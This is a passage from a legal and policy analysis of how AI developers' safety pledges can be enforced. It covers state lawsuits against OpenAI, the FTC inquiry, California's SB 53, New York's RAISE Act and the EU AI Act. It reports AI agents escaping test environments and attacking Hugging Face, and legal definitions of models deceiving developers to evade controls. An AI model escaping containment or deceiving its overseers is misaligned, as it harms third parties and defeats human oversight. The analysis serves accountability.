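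No court decided whether Nike had told the truth. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it in 2003 without a ruling. The two sides settled that September, and Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. The case is good authority for letting such a claim go ahead in California, but it is little evidence of how often one would win.

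Proposition 64, which California voters approved in November 2004, also made private cases like Kasky's much harder to bring. It limits private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. A customer who paid for a product because of a false claim can still qualify, but merely having read the claim is not enough. The restriction does not apply to the attorney general, so advocates who find a misleading safety promise now often need to persuade a public prosecutor to take the case.

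### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over events that began in July. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of experimental models with reduced safeguards. About 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

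In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control, with constant oversight and in secure environments. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had got out, and that by its own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

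If Bonta can prove these facts, he should have little difficulty overcoming a puffery defence, because "constant oversight" can be checked against OpenAI's records. Materiality may be harder to establish. Many people who pay for ChatGPT probably never thought about how OpenAI contained models it had not released. Hugging Face and other outside organisations had far more at stake, but most were not relying on OpenAI's assurances to choose a product.

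OpenAI's alleged breach of its internal policies is also not deceptive by itself, since nobody outside the company could have relied on a policy they had not seen. The breach becomes relevant if OpenAI publicly claimed to follow those policies, or if the policies show that its managers knew which safeguards would be adequate.

Unlike auditors of AI pledges, Bonta's investigators obtained information the company had not published. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to them more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The difference would be strong evidence of deception if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a full account. Bonta says the company has still not given him details of every incident, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

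OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't address the charge of deception, because other companies' difficulties have no bearing on whether OpenAI described its own safeguards accurately.

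Bonta also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. This claim does not depend on any promise, so if he wins on nuisance alone, the case will not be evidence that safety promises can be enforced through deception law.

The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 20 misleading statements, each defendant would owe $50,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A penalty of $1 billion would require 400,000 violations. A count that high is conceivable because California courts have counted individual copies of a misleading communication as separate violations. In 2022 an appeals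 court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

The case is at its earliest stage. On 22 November Bonta was still explaining in his newsletter why he had filed it, and The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) mentions no action by the court.

### The other states

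The attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October. They coordinated the suits and share lawyers, but each filed in their own state's courts. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that ChatGPT was safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026).

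These suits cite a voluntary safety pledge that OpenAI made in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this research less than a year later. The attorneys general describe the unfulfilled pledge as part of a façade of safety.

The research pledge is probably weak evidence of deception by itself. OpenAI can say that it meant the promise and later changed its plans, and few parents would have let their children use ChatGPT because of how the company allocated its computing power. The states have a stronger claim over OpenAI's rating of its app as suitable for children from age 12 or 13, which they also call misleading, because a parent might well rely on an age rating when deciding whether to allow an app. The pledge may still help the states show a pattern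 of the company taking credit for caution it did not practise.

Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October under the state's deceptive trade practices law and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, was in a close race for the US Senate at the time. Elected prosecutors have political reasons to pursue unpopular companies, which makes them more willing to enforce promises but their choice of targets less predictable.

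Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI may already have affected the company's conduct. The state sued in June, and in September it asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. But in late September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a test environment. The escape gave OpenAI a reason to stop apart from the lawsuit, so the timing does not show that the lawsuit caused the pause. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

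### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026, the day after six companies signed the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The inquiry had begun in the summer, so the accord cannot have prompted it.

The agency then issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each was more than 50 pages long and covered marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). To build a deception case, investigators would need both kinds of document to compare what a company told customers with what it knew. But the FTC has not said whether it is considering deception,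 unfairness or both. In the latest reported step, on 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order that turns the company's voluntary promise into a legal duty, with penalties for any later breach. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order after the FTC charged that it had broken its privacy promises to users. Seven years later it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. If the FTC obtained a similar order against an AI company, a pledge could become enforceable after the first breach, provided that the agency kept checking whether the company complied.

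### A lawsuit built on warnings

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any model more capable than their best on that date. They also want the court to stop AI systems from autonomously doing research to build more capable AI.

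This suit relies mainly on the companies' statements about danger, not on their promises to address it. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, whose first plaintiff is Irreplaceable Education Fund, opens with the Hugging Face attack and then quotes executives. It cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. The plaintiffs say the companies are right to be worried. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds that the 63-page complaint relies on the parts of California's law that ban unlawful and unfair practices. Neither part requires proof that anyone was misled.

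That choice suits the nonprofits' aim of stopping AI development altogether, because a company found to have made deceptive statements can often comply by correcting them. The warnings serve as admissions that the companies knew of the risks, but they would be awkward in a deception case, where a company can argue that it never hid the danger. Still, a general warning about the end of the world does not make a specific false claim about a product true. Texas put the same remark by Altman at the top of its complaint, to contrast what he said about AI in general with how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT.

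Because the plaintiffs are private organisations, they have to satisfy Proposition 64. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by ruling that an organisation qualifies if it diverted staff time and other resources to counter a harmful practice, as long as it did not do so just to prepare a lawsuit. The remedy is a bigger obstacle. Hetzscholdt considers the evidence of control problems substantial but thinks it will be much harder to persuade a court that it may suspend a whole category of technology. Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

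### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

If a company can be sued over a safety promise but not over silence, its lawyers may advise it to say nothing. When the US Supreme Court dismissed the Nike case, Justice Stephen Breyer similarly warned that the threat of such lawsuits could discourage companies from speaking about public issues.

Nike's conduct is some evidence for the objection. While the case was pending, it declined to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002 and blamed the lawsuit. Nike had a motive to exaggerate the effect, since it was asking the Supreme Court to rule that such suits suppressed speech. It did not publish another report until 2005, after the settlement and Proposition 64 had reduced its legal risk. That report named more than 700 of its suppliers' factories.

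AI companies were weakening their promises before any state sued them. Anthropic had loosened its commitment to pause, and Google had deleted its ban on weapons work. Competition and the companies' own changes of policy explain these decisions better than fear of deception suits. Since the suits began, the evidence on whether they discourage promises and disclosure has been mixed. Florida's lawsuit did not stop OpenAI from signing the White House accord three months later, although the accord's vague wording gives little basis for a suit. OpenAI also published detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack, but allegedly withheld information from California's investigators.

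Deception law gives companies more reason to keep their promises but little reason not to withdraw them. As the worked illustration earlier suggests, companies may therefore respond to more liability by dropping expensive promises rather than by testing more. This does not always harm the public. If a company never provided the constant oversight it advertised, deleting the claim makes nobody less safe and gives customers a more accurate picture of what they are buying.

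However, a company cannot always avoid a deception claim by rewriting its promises. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, for quietly changing its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had already collected. An AI company that quietly drops a safety commitment might face a similar complaint from customers who signed long contracts because of that commitment, though they would have to show that it mattered to them. Business customers may also refuse to buy from a supplier that will not describe its safeguards in detail.

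Liability could also discourage companies from warning about catastrophic risk, because an executive who reads the nonprofits' complaint might conclude that it is safer to say nothing. But securities law gives companies that sell shares to the public a reason to disclose such risks, since investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out a major one. Anthropic warns in the filing for its share offering, which the nonprofits quote, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

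Companies that promise restraint together also risk antitrust suits. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, making subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers say they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. If the subscribers win, companies will have less reason to make joint promises and more reason to ask for binding rules.

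Researchers could test the objection that liability makes promises vaguer by applying Zhu's method to safety frameworks published before and after the 2026 lawsuits. If the objection is right, OpenAI's wording should have weakened more than that of rivals no state has sued. The comparison would have to exclude wording that California's frontier AI statute now requires, since a company cannot avoid that part of its legal exposure by saying less.

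## Laws that require companies to follow their published frameworks

A deception suit can succeed only if a company has misled people about what it does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is more direct. Since 1 January 2026, it has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and the European Union have adopted related laws.

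### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

- publish a framework on managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, and risks from models used only inside the company;
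- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith;
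- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

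Companies, rather than the state, decide what their frameworks promise. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that handled the bill, said companies would be "defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025)). If a company has promised only to act "as appropriate", it is therefore hard to show that it broke its promise, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a breach.

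The law also lets companies withdraw commitments easily. As Zhu points out, a company can weaken its framework and explain the change up to 30 days afterwards, without having to list what it changed. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause training in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

Large developers that break the law face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In the earlier illustration, a promised test cost $10 million. A company that skipped the test and was certain to pay one maximum penalty would still save $9 million. The penalty can therefore enforce an expensive promise only if a court counts many violations, or if the company also loses customers, staff or investors because of the case.

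ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law also has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, the attorney general's suspicions and tips from employees. SB 53 does protect employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

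SB 53's protection for employees who report violations fills a gap that California's own experts had described. They noted that a company might not break any existing law by releasing a model without following its safety policy, so an employee who reported it might have no protection. Under SB 53, breaking the policy is a violation. But the protection does not cover contractors, who include many of the outside testers who could discover a violation.

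SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI probably had to report it under the law only if it met the fourth definition.

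### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so advocates have not yet been able to use it.

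The EU started with a binding law, the AI Act, which places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to maintain a safety and security framework and give each update to the EU's AI Office. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means.

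| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who receives the framework | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | Mainly the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
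| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The EU's penalties are much larger. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, more than the cost of most safety tests. But the EU's rules give outsiders less information. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, notes that companies make their EU disclosures privately to a government agency, while California's are less detailed but public. Mistral, for example, signed the Code but never published the framework it promised at Seoul, so the AI Office may have a document from Mistral that campaigners cannot quote.

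### How company frameworks became the model for SB 53

SB 53 is openly based on what companies were already doing. The act's findings state that major developers had voluntarily made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that every large developer would face the same rules. Encode AI, a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, described it in nearly the same words.

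Anthropic supported SB 53 for similar reasons. It told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed, and warned that without a law, companies might scale back their safety programmes to compete. This is good evidence that the voluntary frameworks made the bill easier to support, and a sign that the bill required little new from Anthropic.

The 2024 Seoul summit had a less direct influence. The act's findings do not mention it, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before it. The summit probably helped mainly by spreading the practice, since twelve companies had published frameworks by the time researchers assessed them. That made it harder to argue that a legal duty to publish one was impractical.

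An expert report also shaped SB 53. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by Wiener, and asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise on what to do instead. The group's report, published in June 2025, did not endorse any bill but recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's office then changed SB 53 to "more closely align" with the report, according to Tech Policy Press.

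The final law departs from the report in two ways. The experts emphasised independent evaluation, but legislators removed a requirement that companies undergo outside audits starting in 2030. The experts also cautioned against using company size to decide whom to regulate, because small developers can make risky models. Industry groups quoted that warning when they opposed the bill, but the legislature kept the revenue threshold.

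### The first allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had taken effect about six weeks earlier. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says there was no definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

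OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, linked a "High" rating to safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. Midas alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model rated "High" could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

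OpenAI's answer has two problems. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", but it set out the narrower reading in the new model's own safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Midas pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks on its own. According to Model Republic, two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the framework was not ambiguous. Model Republic adds that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

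A court could settle the question afterwards, but only if the attorney general sued. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law and could not confirm or deny any investigation. If he did sue, acting in good faith might not be a full defence for OpenAI. SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework.

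### The Astra allegation

In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its new legal duties. It divides the risks into cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI promised to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier in each category.

On 14 September Midas alleged that OpenAI had not done this for any major release since: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. The reports OpenAI published with these models do not mention the tiers (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices "align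 with specific regulatory requirements".

This allegation is stronger than the one in February, because anyone can check whether a report contains a tier. Even if OpenAI assigned tiers privately, that would not be enough, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it makes under its framework. OpenAI's best argument is that its Preparedness Framework ratings cover the same risks. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, "critical", but less so for loss of control, which Midas says the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

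Even if the state won completely, OpenAI might pay little. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court treated each of the three model releases as one violation. If it counted every missing tier separately, across four categories for each model, there would be 12 violations and a maximum penalty of $12 million.

The case also raises the question of which document the law makes binding. Alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic too has a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found that the framework's change log describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosts them. If courts decide that only the compliance document counts, companies could keep their more ambitious promises in a document that no one can enforce.

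No public finding has followed either allegation. California was already investigating the Hugging Face attack when Midas published its September analysis. The California Attorney General's Office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month and said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. The cover of the Attorney General's November complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute, so the case could still involve SB 53.

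### Complaining without the right to sue

Midas could do a lot without a right to sue. It compared OpenAI's framework with its model reports, explained the gap to journalists, and got the company to defend its reading in public. OpenAI has now publicly said that its February wording was ambiguous, which will make the same defence harder to use if it does not change the wording. Midas's analysis also saves work for the attorney general's staff, who have many other industries to watch.

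But Midas cannot demand OpenAI's internal assessments, so it cannot find out whether the company assigned the missing tiers. It also cannot make the attorney general investigate or disclose whether he is investigating. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to review their reports. The incident reports that companies file are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summary, due from January 2027, will not identify the companies.

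A customer who lost money might also be able to sue under the unfair competition law, because SB 53 does not limit remedies under other laws. The customer would argue that breaking the framework was an unlawful practice. No court has ruled on this argument, and a company would reply that the legislature authorized only the attorney general to enforce SB 53.

Advocates can also face legal demands from the companies they criticise. In October 2025 Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that someone had come to his door in Oklahoma to demand every text, email and document he had about OpenAI's governance and investors (Fortune, 2025). Encode's general counsel described a similar demand. OpenAI made these demands during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Whatever OpenAI's reason, responding to such a demand can take a tiny organisation weeks, even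 if a large company's lawyers can draft it in an afternoon.

### OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general

Charity law made one of OpenAI's promises legally enforceable long before SB 53. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and the state attorney general can take it to court if it does not. So when OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could sell shares to the public, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object.

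California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for a year and a half before he agreed to OpenAI's recapitalization plan. His office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions meant to protect the charity's assets, give priority to safety and keep OpenAI in California. A signed memorandum left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. It gave the foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board, and required the foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources.

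A year later, campaigners found in the *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on board governance "but not the intent". The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. That made two of its eleven directors independent of the company's board. The campaigners were harsher on safety. They objected that OpenAI had dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring and had dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. They also doubted that the safety committee had enough resources.

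These campaigners opposed the deal's structure from the start, so their grades are best read as advocacy. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that also wants stronger oversight, gives a slightly more favourable account. It reports that the foundation had used some of its powers, although few details are public, and sees warning signs that the foundation's oversight is not independent enough. Both accounts fit the earlier point about precise wording, since OpenAI met the requirement that had a number and a date, while people can still argue about what "proper" staffing means.

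Bonta had much more power over the restructuring than SB 53 gives him over a safety framework. He could have gone to court to block a deal that OpenAI needed, whereas breaching a framework exposes the company to a penalty it can easily afford. The Soviet government similarly made its concessions at Madrid because it still wanted something from the other side. OpenAI now has its new structure, so Bonta would have to enforce the memorandum without the threat of blocking the deal.

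Charity law gave campaigners little more access than SB 53 does. In May 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI could only ask Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which OpenAI executives hold shares. Musk sued over the abandoned nonprofit mission, but a jury found he had waited too long, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026).

### Whether the pledges helped or delayed the law

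There is a strong case that voluntary pledges provided the basis for the content of SB 53. Legislators took an existing kind of document, made it compulsory, and added a penalty for breaking it, so they did not have to invent a safety standard for a technology that few of them understood. The companies had also weakened their best argument against the bill, since they could hardly call frameworks unworkable after publishing their own.

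The case is weaker on timing. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and the legislature passed it that August. The bill would have required developers to have safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and undergo yearly outside audits, and would have made them liable for serious harm. Before most companies had published a framework, then, a stricter law in California needed only the governor's signature.

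Critics can point out that SB 53 dropped the liability provisions, and that late amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited most incident reports to cases of actual harm. New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation by the same amount. The requirements left in California's law were mostly things the leading companies already did voluntarily, which Downs and colleagues would call a shallow agreement.

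The pledges did not necessarily cause the weakening. In the part of his veto message that the Assembly committee quotes, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. He did not argue there that voluntary promises were enough. The industry associations that wanted SB 53 amended complained mainly about its scope, trade secrets and penalties, and they would probably have lobbied just as hard if no company had signed a pledge.

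In one clear attempt to use a pledge in place of a law, OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 proposing that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature accepted only a small part of this. California may let companies follow a federal standard for reporting incidents, even one in a nonbinding guidance document, if it is at least about as strict as the state's own. The document then becomes binding on any company that chooses this option, because failing to meet the standard violates SB 53.

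The pledges therefore probably made a modest law easier to pass and a demanding one harder, because they set expectations about what was reasonable to ask. Without them, California might have had a stricter law or none, depending mostly on what Newsom would have signed. He said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", but he had vetoed a stricter bill.

The Hugging Face attack may have changed what companies will accept. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go beyond SB 53's reporting rules, according to Fortune (2026). Its requests included shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the campaigners' report card. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which contained both. Even if the legislature agreed, audits would take time to arrange. In its review of OpenAI's separate proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the proposal relies on agreed test methods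 and certified assessors that do not exist yet.
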